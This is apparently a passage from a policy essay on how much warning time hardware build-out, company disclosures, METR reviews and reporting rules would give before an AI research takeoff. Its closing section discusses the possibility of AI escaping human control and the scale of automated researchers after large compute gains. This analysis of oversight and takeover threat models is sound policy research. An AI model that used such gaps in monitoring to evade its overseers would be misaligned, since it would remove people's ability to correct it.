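| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1.8 | 2028 |
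| Meta Hyperion | 1.6 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 | 2027 |

These data centres open in stages, so a site's completion date is a poor guide to when a company can start using it. In *OpenAI Stargate*, Stewart and Cottier (2026) expected the seven American sites of OpenAI's Stargate project to exceed 9 gigawatts in total by 2029. Only 0.3 gigawatts was running in April 2026, all of it in Abilene, Texas. By November, the Abilene site had passed 0.8 gigawatts.

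Companies made many of the decisions behind this capacity some time ago. Creative Strategies' *Counting Real AI Capacity* argues that purchases made in 2024 and 2025 largely determined who would have an advantage in usable capacity in 2027 and 2028.

### How much compute is already on the way

Epoch AI records a future site only after construction has started. Its records therefore reasonably approximate the compute that will arrive without any new decision to build, although companies may still have to order chips for some sites or approve later phases.

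Globaia (2026) added up the records for 86 sites month by month, using data from early September. It measured compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put those sites' share of the world's AI compute at 44%, which implies a world total of about 32 million H100-equivalents. The table's low estimate for the world assumes that no other site grows, and its high estimate assumes that all the others grow as fast as the tracked ones.

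| Date | Tracked sites (millions) | World, low estimate (millions) | World, high estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 13.9 | 32 | 32 |
| End of 2027 | 51.9 | 70 | 118 |
| End of 2028 | 64.0 | 82 | 145 |

Some of that growth has already happened. At the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, the world's stock would have reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by early December. Even if nobody starts another data centre, the stock is therefore due to reach 1.7 to 2.9 times today's level by the end of 2027, and 2 to 3.6 times by the end of 2028.

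The high estimate is probably too high, because Epoch AI looks for the largest new sites and older ones have less room to grow. It also requires chip sales to keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, which is uncertain while memory and advanced wafers are scarce. Globaia's *The Build-out* explains that the monthly totals follow straight lines between observations, so they count compute at half-built sites too early. On the other hand, only three of the 86 sites are in China, and the records leave out projects that companies have paid for but not begun. The *Compute Forecast* published with AI 2027 expected 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which is within the range.

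If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 3.6 times its September level by the end of 2027 and 9 times by the end of 2028. Sites already under construction could supply nearly all of the growth in 2027 but only about half of the stock needed for 2028. Companies have ordered enough to sustain the trend for a year or so, but not everything a takeoff might use.

The remaining warning time therefore depends heavily on how much more compute the takeoff needs. The table assumes that the first clear sign came in December 2026.

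| World compute needed, compared with December 2026 | When sites already under construction supply it | Remaining hardware warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Between June 2027 (high estimate) and November 2028 (low estimate) | 6 to 23 months |
| 3 times | February 2028 at the earliest | At least 14 months |
| 10 times | Never | A full lead time, starting with a new order |

The fourth premise therefore fails on the high estimate if a takeoff needs twice the world's present compute, but the low estimate leaves nearly two years of warning. The premise still holds if a takeoff needs ten times the present compute.

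### What could delay or divert it

Construction delays add to the remaining warning time. In June 2026, Bloomberg cited figures from the research firm Sightline Climate suggesting that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity due in the United States that year were under construction. SemiAnalysis replied that the 12-gigawatt figure was wrong by a multiple, but it also identified delays, including a site for Oracle that had slipped to 2029 because it lacked a gas pipeline.

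Forecasts for 2027 are similarly disputed. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that the world would add about 25 gigawatts, half of what Ontiveros and colleagues expect. They reply that 40 campuses totalling more than 24 gigawatts are already at an advanced stage, most of them with cooling and electrical equipment in place. SemiAnalysis sells its construction data to investors, but this claim is fairly specific and satellite images could refute it. If the sites Epoch AI tracks are representative, the world will add about 27 gigawatts of IT power in 2027, or 32 to 40 with overheads, which is between the two forecasts.

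Expected completion dates for individual sites move both later and earlier. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to be fully running by September 2027, but a year later it expected the second quarter of 2028. If every site slipped by a similar amount, about eight months, the shortest warning in the table would rise from 6 months to 14. Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects 2028.

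Cancellations mostly affect projects at an earlier stage. SynMax, which sells data on construction, says it has never seen a company abandon a project after clearing the land. Companies do pause projects, as Microsoft did with the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) lists eight projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or stopped, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. Even so, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found that companies were starting more projects than before. Local opposition seems more likely to reduce the compute that arrives in 2029 than the compute due in 2027.

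Announced capacity should be treated as less certain than capacity under construction. SpaceX plans to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027, but Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, found only 3.6 gigawatts under construction in November. They think the plan is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. By the formula, though, most of the lead time for the remainder is still ahead.

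Power is a more general obstacle. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) concludes that the American grid cannot expand quickly enough, and forecasts that on-site generators will supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection but can create a wait for gas, as the Oracle site shows.

Money is getting tighter too. The four big spenders' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Still, Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A financial crisis would probably hit new orders before existing ones, which companies have already promised to pay for. If the crisis came after the data centres opened, the chips would still be there,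 and researchers could rent them for less.

Customers are also waiting for the new capacity. In the main American markets, only 1.4% of data-centre space was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If that pattern continued, most new compute would go to companies that are not trying to automate AI research.

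Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's tripled. These rates may not continue. Four of the five sites in the table of largest data centres are for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or SpaceX, all of which develop their own models. These companies will use part of the capacity to serve customers, but they could later move it to research. A developer could therefore double its compute sooner than the world does.

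### Spent warning or early warning

Building data centres early can reduce the warning time that slow hardware construction would otherwise provide. Much of the construction time passes while people regard the building as ordinary business. By the time AI gives them reason to worry, the next doubling of the world's compute may be only six months away, and companies will already have signed contracts to pay for it.

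The construction of data centres can also serve as the warning. The spending is public, and a government that took it seriously in 2024 would have had three years or more before many of the largest sites opened. A software breakthrough would probably give only months of notice.

Companies would build many of the same data centres even if nobody expected a takeoff, which makes construction a weaker warning sign. Suppose an observer puts the chance of a takeoff by the end of 2028 at 20%, and thinks construction on this scale is twice as likely if a takeoff is coming as it would be if AI were merely a good business. Seeing the construction should raise the observer's estimate to 33%. If construction is only 1.2 times as likely, the estimate should rise to just 23%. The smaller ratio seems closer to the truth, because customers are competing for nearly every free chip, and a three-point rise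 is unlikely to persuade a legislature to act.

Data centre construction is much better evidence of how large a takeoff could be. Anyone can estimate roughly how much compute will exist at the end of 2028, and from that how many AI researchers it could run, without knowing whether a takeoff will happen. Governments could use this estimate to decide what to have ready.

These two views mainly disagree about when to start counting the warning time. The sites due in 2028 still give a year or two of notice to a government willing to prepare for a possible takeoff, but much of that time will be gone for one that waits for clear evidence from AI itself. The second kind of government seems more common. Many people already object to data centres, but not necessarily because they see them as a sign of a takeoff. The environment appears to be a large part of the reason. In a Pew Research Center survey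 in the summer of 2026, 54% of American adults said data centres were mostly bad for the environment.

### Slowing construction now

If early building uses up the warning time, a limit on new construction would restore some of it, but not soon. Suppose governments everywhere banned new data centres from January 2027 but let companies finish those already under way. The ban would hardly change how much compute arrived in 2027, and the world could still have two to three and a half times today's stock by the end of 2028. But once the ban ended, a company that wanted ten times as much compute would have to start building from nothing, which would give outsiders nearly a full lead time to respond.

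Governments could act faster by stopping half-finished sites, but a paused project stays as close to completion as it was when work stopped. A building that was six months from completion would still need about six months once work resumed, plus the time it takes to bring the builders back. An empty building with power needs only chips. If chip factories kept running during the pause, companies could stockpile their output and install it all at once, much as Hadshar and Lintz feared would happen under a ban on large training runs. A pause in construction therefore preserves more warning if chip production slows as well.

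The case for stopping construction is weaker if data centres are seen as an early warning. A halt would also deprive ordinary customers of compute, and the evidence for it would be ambiguous. It might make more sense to use the warning time for preparations that take years, such as setting up a regulator or agreeing on what evidence would justify a halt. Governments could also require operators to accept such a halt as a condition of permits for new sites, since their agreement would be much harder to get after the sites had opened.

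A halt in one country could also push construction elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, so an American halt would have a large effect at first. But companies could then build in places where outsiders have less access to permits and other records, which would make the early warning harder to read.

Slowing construction would not stop a developer that has already reached the sufficiency point. For a developer that has not, the aim would be to limit how much compute can arrive before anyone can respond. A government that needs 18 months to act would want existing compute, plus everything due in the next 18 months, to total less than a takeoff requires. Nobody knows how much a takeoff requires, so the government could only guess how many sites to stop.

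## What outsiders can see in each kind of takeoff

The fifth premise of the hardware-delay argument is that outsiders can see developers adding compute and can tell whether it signals a takeoff. A gigawatt data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose is harder to judge, because a company that expects a takeoff builds the same things as a company with many paying customers. A takeoff that needs only software may involve no visible construction, and AI companies hold most of the figures that would reveal it.

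### Signs of a compute-bound takeoff

The table lists the main signs, with rough times based on the lead times of 2025 and 2026.

| Sign | Time before the compute is usable | Who can see it | How well it separates a takeoff from ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory construction | 3 to 5 years | Anyone | Poorly, since a factory can serve many kinds of customer |
| Power contracts and equipment orders | 2 to 4 years | Utilities and suppliers, sometimes regulators | Poorly |
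| Permits | 1 to 3 years | Anyone who reads local records | Poorly, since they give a site's size but not its use |
| Satellite images | Months to 2 years | Anyone who buys them | Poorly, though they are good evidence of size |
| Chip orders | About 6 months, or longer in a shortage | Buyers, chip designers and their suppliers | Somewhat better, since they show which developer wants what |
| Company accounts | Up to several years, for purchase commitments | Anyone, if the company publishes accounts | Better, if commitments outgrow revenue |

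Outsiders can learn the least about a buildup's purpose from its earliest signs, because almost any customer could use a gas turbine or a new chip factory. A chip order is more specific, but it may come only months before delivery, and buyers and sellers usually keep the details private.

So far, ordinary business growth explains most of the developers' chip purchases. Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and its compute spending about fourfold. A company whose revenue grows faster than its compute spending can justify buying more chips without a takeoff. If a developer's spending commitments outgrew its revenue for several quarters, that would be stronger evidence of a takeoff, although over-optimistic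 managers could produce the same pattern.

Companies sometimes state their purpose, which satellite images can't show. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than Tully's count, and reads its stock-market filing as a plan to have AI improve AI. The filing is evidence of what Anthropic wants to do, but much weaker evidence that it will succeed.

Seeing all six signs together is weaker evidence of a takeoff than seeing six independent signs, because strong demand for AI services would produce all six. In the earlier example, an observer put the chance of a takeoff by the end of 2028 at 20%, and construction was 1.2 times as likely if a takeoff was coming. Seeing that one sign raises the estimate to 23%. Six independent signs of the same strength would raise it to 43%, but the estimate after seeing these six should stay much closer to 23%.

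A compute-bound takeoff should eventually produce more distinctive signs. Greenblatt and Mallen imagined OpenAI selling AI labour to ASML while chip production rose sharply. Developers might also pay chipmakers to build production lines for them, but memory buyers have reportedly made such offers already during what looks like an ordinary shortage. These signs would probably appear only after AI had begun to speed up its own development. If developers then needed new factories to go further, outsiders would still have years to respond.

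### Signs of a software-only takeoff

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, looks for evidence on whether the returns to software research start above 1, whether experiments need a lot of compute, and how soon the returns diminish.

The most direct evidence about the initial returns would be software efficiency at the leading companies doubling in less and less time. But the post points out that this trend would not show whether extra labour or extra experiment compute was responsible, a problem that has already made the returns hard to estimate. An observer therefore needs to consider several figures together.

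| Sign | Who holds the figure | What outsiders get | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves more research labour | The developer, from work logs and staff surveys | Occasional summaries | Staff may overestimate the help they get |
| Software efficiency grows faster | The developer, from its training records | Estimates from released models and their prices | Larger training runs may account for some of the gain |
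| Equal gains take less and less time | The developer, including for unreleased models | Test scores, usually after release | A one-time jump can look similar |
| Experiment compute per researcher falls while progress speeds up | The developer | Almost nothing | The figure depends on whether AI agents count as researchers |

Labour savings should appear first, because AI has to do some of the research before the research can speed up. Faster efficiency growth comes next. Outsiders usually see higher test scores last, after the company has trained and released a new model. Some models never reach outsiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal Anthropic model, disclosed in August 2026, that the company does not plan to release.

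Experiment compute per researcher would help most in telling whether AI labour or extra compute is speeding up progress. If it falls while efficiency grows faster, AI labour is probably making up for scarce chips. If it rises, extra chips may explain much of the speed-up. It matters a great deal whether AI agents count as researchers. A company that doubles its compute and runs a thousand times as many agents has more compute per person, but far less per researcher if agents are included.

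Labour savings are hard to interpret, even from Anthropic's own figures. According to a paper by Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. This is probably the better warning sign, since it more closely measures how much of the research AI has taken over. Still, the company decides what counts as a piece of work, and the 26% may be the easiest work.

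Outsiders can look for indirect evidence. If a developer with few chips kept pace with the leaders, that would suggest experiments need little compute, unless the developer was copying the leaders' methods. Public test scores can also show acceleration, which Epoch AI found on three measures. But those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

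### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic in 2026 is a favourable case for testing what outsiders can learn, because it published regular risk reports and let METR examine internal data.

In its February report, Anthropic said the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had used a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for more leading indicators.

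Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

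In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra describes the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation is plausibly responsible, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

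METR's finding that the pace had roughly doubled does not settle whether Cotra is right. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If the fastest sustained pace from that earlier period was a third above METR's average, METR's doubling would be only a 1.5-fold speed-up under the policy. The condition about causes is easier to meet, since automation only has to be a plausible explanation.

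The delay in reporting is clearer than the size of the speed-up. Outsiders learned on 5 November that Anthropic might have crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. After AI takes over a company's research, ten doublings of software efficiency might take 6 to 18 months, and a 16-week delay would use up much of that warning. If few improvements need a new model, the doublings might take as little as three months, and the same delay would use up all of it.

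Better access would shorten the delay but would not remove all the doubt. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

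All this evidence came from a company that chose to cooperate. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and a company that wanted to hide a takeoff would not have invited METR in.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Independent tests make outsiders less dependent on what companies choose to disclose, but the best models are becoming too capable for these tests to measure well. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that task length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent rate METR measured, one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often estimated how long they would take people instead of timing anyone.

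By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had by then added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

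These results are somewhat reassuring, because a company cannot hand over all its research to AI that lacks judgement about what to study. But such tests are a poor source of warning. People have to assess many of the answers, which is slow and expensive. Also, when every model fails a test, the result doesn't show how close the next model is to passing.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the recent rate, that is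 about five months of progress. A government that planned to act when AI could complete month-long projects might therefore act about five months too early or too late, even if it knew the trend almost exactly.

### Why compute thresholds could miss a software-only takeoff

Several laws use training compute to determine which AI models to regulate. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

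In the United States, the thresholds are in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. A 2023 executive order had set a federal reporting threshold at that level, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

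Such thresholds are a reasonable way to identify developers with a lot of resources, but they are much less useful for detecting acceleration. The leading companies already train models above both thresholds, so a regulator learns little about whether progress has sped up when one of them trains another.

Better software also reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. At Epoch AI's central estimate of a tenfold gain each year, developers could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations using 10<sup>25</sup> a year later. After ten doublings of efficiency in a software-only takeoff, they would need about 10<sup>23</sup>, a hundredth of the EU threshold. The European Commission can lower its threshold or designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

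The compute that matters most may not count toward any model's reported training total. Running AI researchers is inference, and their experiments are mostly small, separate training runs. Neither adds to a new model's training compute unless the company uses the results to train it. A company could therefore run a hundred times as many AI researchers without reporting a larger training run.

Models that stay inside a company are another gap. The EU's duties mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market, so they may not cover one used only for internal research. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But it does not require them to report how fast their research is moving or how much of it AI does.

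### What governments could ask companies to report

As an alternative, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in 2025 that a law could cover companies based on their annual spending on AI research and development. This would count spending on experiments and on running AI researchers, but the total would not show how a company divided its compute between the two.

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has a more detailed list. Its authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require regular figures on:

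- how much AI research AI systems do
- how fast AI is progressing
- how companies divide their research spending
- whether and how companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions

These figures would cover most of the signs of a software-only takeoff if companies reported experiments separately from running AI researchers. Auditors already inside a company could also have noticed a change in July without waiting for a special investigation.

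The paper also calls for powers to act, including safety requirements, ways to shut down dangerous experiments and a limit on how fast capabilities grow. It acknowledges that an intelligence explosion may not happen. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the paper's reasons for doubt, including limited compute, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

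Much of the paper's evidence on automation comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and people from both companies helped write it. They know the subject unusually well, but their employers benefit when investors believe AI can do research. Outside audits would make the companies' figures more credible.

The speed limit would also be hard to enforce in practice. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A regulator with similar evidence could not have shown whether Anthropic was exceeding a limit of twice the old pace.

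Compute is easier to measure than the speed of progress, so a government could limit research compute instead, as Dean and Larsen propose that companies do by agreement. With the exponents Tadepalli used, halving both the number of AI researchers and the compute for experiments would halve the pace of software progress. But as software becomes more efficient, the same chips support more AI researchers and perhaps more useful tests. The government might have to halve the limit every time efficiency doubles to keep restricting research as much as before.

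It would also need figures often enough to keep up. If software efficiency doubled every month, it would rise eightfold between quarterly reports, but only about 40% between the fortnightly reports that Dean and Larsen suggest.

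## When software progress slows and hardware takes over

Software gains cannot continue forever on a fixed stock of chips. Eventually the remaining improvements become too small or too hard to find, and AI can advance much further only with better chips and, after that, more chip factories. A government that missed its chance to respond during rapid software progress might get another at this handoff from software to hardware, because developers would again have to wait for hardware.

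### How the handoff happens

In the median case of Forethought's simulation, r, the return to research effort, starts at 1.2 and falls to zero at the limits of software, 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. On those figures, r falls below 1 after a little under two orders of magnitude. After that, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Few people would notice that moment, because AI would still be improving much faster than it did in the early 2020s. The median simulation begins with software improving at eight times its old pace, which makes AI as a whole improve about four times as fast even without new chips. At that rate, effective compute grows by three orders of magnitude in roughly nine months, instead of about three years at the old pace. The ten doublings in the earlier example took only about three months because they were doublings of research labour, which grows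 faster than effective compute.

Once software gains dwindle, the pace of AI progress depends mainly on hardware. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 2.4 years. AI could speed this up within months by designing better chips, and within years by helping to build factories.

Davidson and colleagues consider three scenarios fairly plausible.

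| Scenario | What software does | What hardware does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Progress does not accelerate through software, or even through software and better chips together | Growth starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates as AI and robots build more factories |
| Bumpy | A rapid burst slows after about three orders of magnitude | Acceleration resumes later, somewhat slowly at first |
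| Rapid | A burst of six or more orders of magnitude takes only months | Better technology has already shortened the hardware delays, so progress never noticeably pauses |

The burst in the bumpy scenario is, by their conversion, about as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Only this scenario has a second warning period. The gradual scenario has one long warning period, and the rapid scenario has none after the burst begins.

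### The odds and the limits

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how likely progress is to accelerate once AI has taken over each part of the work, and how far it could then go.

| Work that AI has taken over | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip research | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
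| Software, chip research and chip production | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude |

Taken at face value, these odds give a 50% chance that software alone is enough for acceleration, a 25% chance that it also needs better chips, a 15% chance that it needs more factories as well, and a 10% chance that it never happens. So there is a 40% chance that acceleration has to wait for hardware from the start. The bumpy scenario is part of the first 50%, because software does accelerate for a while.

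The odds rise with each row because research on chips has had higher returns than research on software. Doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Some of those inputs were physical, so doubling only the intellectual work would achieve less, but Davidson and colleagues still expect more than one doubling. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so even a small improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

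To estimate the limits of software, they assume that training AI to match top human experts takes 10<sup>29</sup> operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup>. Matching human efficiency would therefore gain five orders of magnitude, and they guess another seven are possible beyond it. Better chip technology would add about two orders of magnitude within the current approach, or six if chips come close to Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for ordinary computing. More factories would add about five, using only energy captured on Earth.

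Davidson and colleagues call all these numbers very rough. The order of the rows is more credible than any single figure. Their summary gives software 13 orders of magnitude, while their main text gives 12. Forethought's later paper assumed a tenth of the training compute and estimated 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. It also put the chance of acceleration through software at 60% rather than 50%. The odds don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the real chance of acceleration is lower in every row.

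### When a stall would give warning

A stall in software gives people a useful second warning only if:

1. software stalls before AI is beyond human correction
2. new chips and factories still take a long time
3. people recognise the stall as temporary.

All three conditions depend on how capable AI has become by then. A weak AI is easier to correct and less able to speed up construction, so the first two conditions will tend to hold or fail together.

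### How much AI could shorten construction

A new advanced chip factory takes about four years to build and bring to full production. The table shows how long this would take if AI sped up the work. The last column gives the time if 12 of the 48 months go to physical processes that nobody can speed up.

| Speed-up | Months left if every step gets faster | Months left if 12 months are fixed |
|---|---|---|
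| 2 times | 24 | 30 |
| 4 times | 12 | 21 |
| 10 times | About 5 | About 16 |

A government that needs 18 months to act would have enough time after a twofold speed-up in either column. After a fourfold speed-up, it would have enough only if the fixed year is real.

Some of the present delay in building chip factories has nothing to do with technology. According to figures in Semiconductor Digest from Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 chip factories, building one takes about 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States, from permits and design to the first wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the slower American pace to permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction. An Exyte executive also cites experience, since Taiwanese crews can work from drawings with half the usual detail. American construction could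 therefore become about twice as fast without any AI. But Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, already builds at that speed.

Finishing the building early also helps little if the machines arrive late. One factory can hold 2,000 of them, and Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts equipment at over 80% of a factory's total cost. Toolmakers such as ASML and Applied Materials have long backlogs and would have to expand their own plants before they could deliver sooner, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. To get factories running sooner, AI would have to speed up the toolmakers and their suppliers as well as construction.

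In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States examines which steps AGI could speed up. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. It could plan construction, trace defects and train technicians much faster. But it could not make concrete reach full strength in much less than a month, or reveal faults that appear only after weeks of test running. An EUV lithography machine takes seven to nine months to assemble and install.

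The longest delay comes from learning to make chips that work. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a changed setting at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 that no simulation predicts. One pass through the factory can take months, and companies making the most advanced chips have needed one to two years of running wafers, studying the failures and trying again. AI could analyse each batch almost immediately, but it would still have to wait for the factory to finish the next one.

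The engineer guesses that AGI would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to only 17 or 18%, even with capable humanoid robots. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The estimate covers only the next two to three years, and few factories started after AGI arrived could open in that time. It is also a poor guide to AI far better than any human engineer, which might learn more from each wafer and need fewer passes. The list of slow physical steps is stronger evidence than the percentage, and it makes a fixed year or so plausible.

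Researchers who study an "industrial explosion", in which robots build ever more robots and factories, expect much faster growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machines. With 2017 production methods, physical output could double about once a year. But the first doubling would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double.

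*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical essay using the same method, examines construction delays. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, and robot crews working day and night might need three to six months. Even if buildings took about four years, the essay's figures imply that a fully automated economy would double in about a year and a half, because many projects would be under way at once. This matters for warning time because the economy could grow explosively while each new chip factory still took years to open.

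In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could run its own mines, power plants and chip factories without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee, a technology journalist, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He argues that robots break down too often and that much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those tasks because the chip shortage makes it profitable.

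AI could speed up construction long before it can do without human workers. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, with Davidson and MacAskill, divides an industrial explosion into phases, and AI directs human workers in the first. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts people would tolerate it.

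The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) raise a more general objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They model production as a chain of tasks in which output depends on the weakest link, so the tasks left to people limit output even if machines do most tasks extremely well. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes in their model, but only around 2060. Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This reply addresses a shortage of labour, but chipmaking also has several steps that are slow however many workers there are.

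Others think all these estimates are too cautious. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots and create a robot economy in months. Forethought's own essay *The industrial explosion* suggests that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, by analogy with living things such as fruit flies. One reader objected that this underrates superintelligence, since evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible design. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such analogies weak evidence and notes that almost nobody has worked out how long a specific technology would take to develop with a vast supply of AI labour.

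One to two years is a more defensible guess than five months for the first chip factories begun after a stall. Existing factories could produce better chips within months, so a government would have to plan around both delays.

### What AI could do after three orders of magnitude

Slow factory production does not help if AI has already escaped human control. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that once AI has taken over a company's research, each tenfold rise in effective compute gives the company about 3 times as many AI copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and 1.2 standard deviations more able. A standard deviation here measures the spread of ability within a profession. In a field of two million people, the best person is nearly five standard deviations above the average.

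Applying those rates to the bumpy scenario gives the middle column below.

| | At full automation | After 3 orders of magnitude | After 6 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 540,000 | About 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | About 100 times | About 200 times |
| Ability compared with the best human researchers | Slightly below | About 3 standard deviations above | About 6 standard deviations above |

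After three orders of magnitude, the company would have the labour of more than 50 million researchers. Each would be as far above the best human as someone in the top few thousand of that two-million-person field is above its median member.

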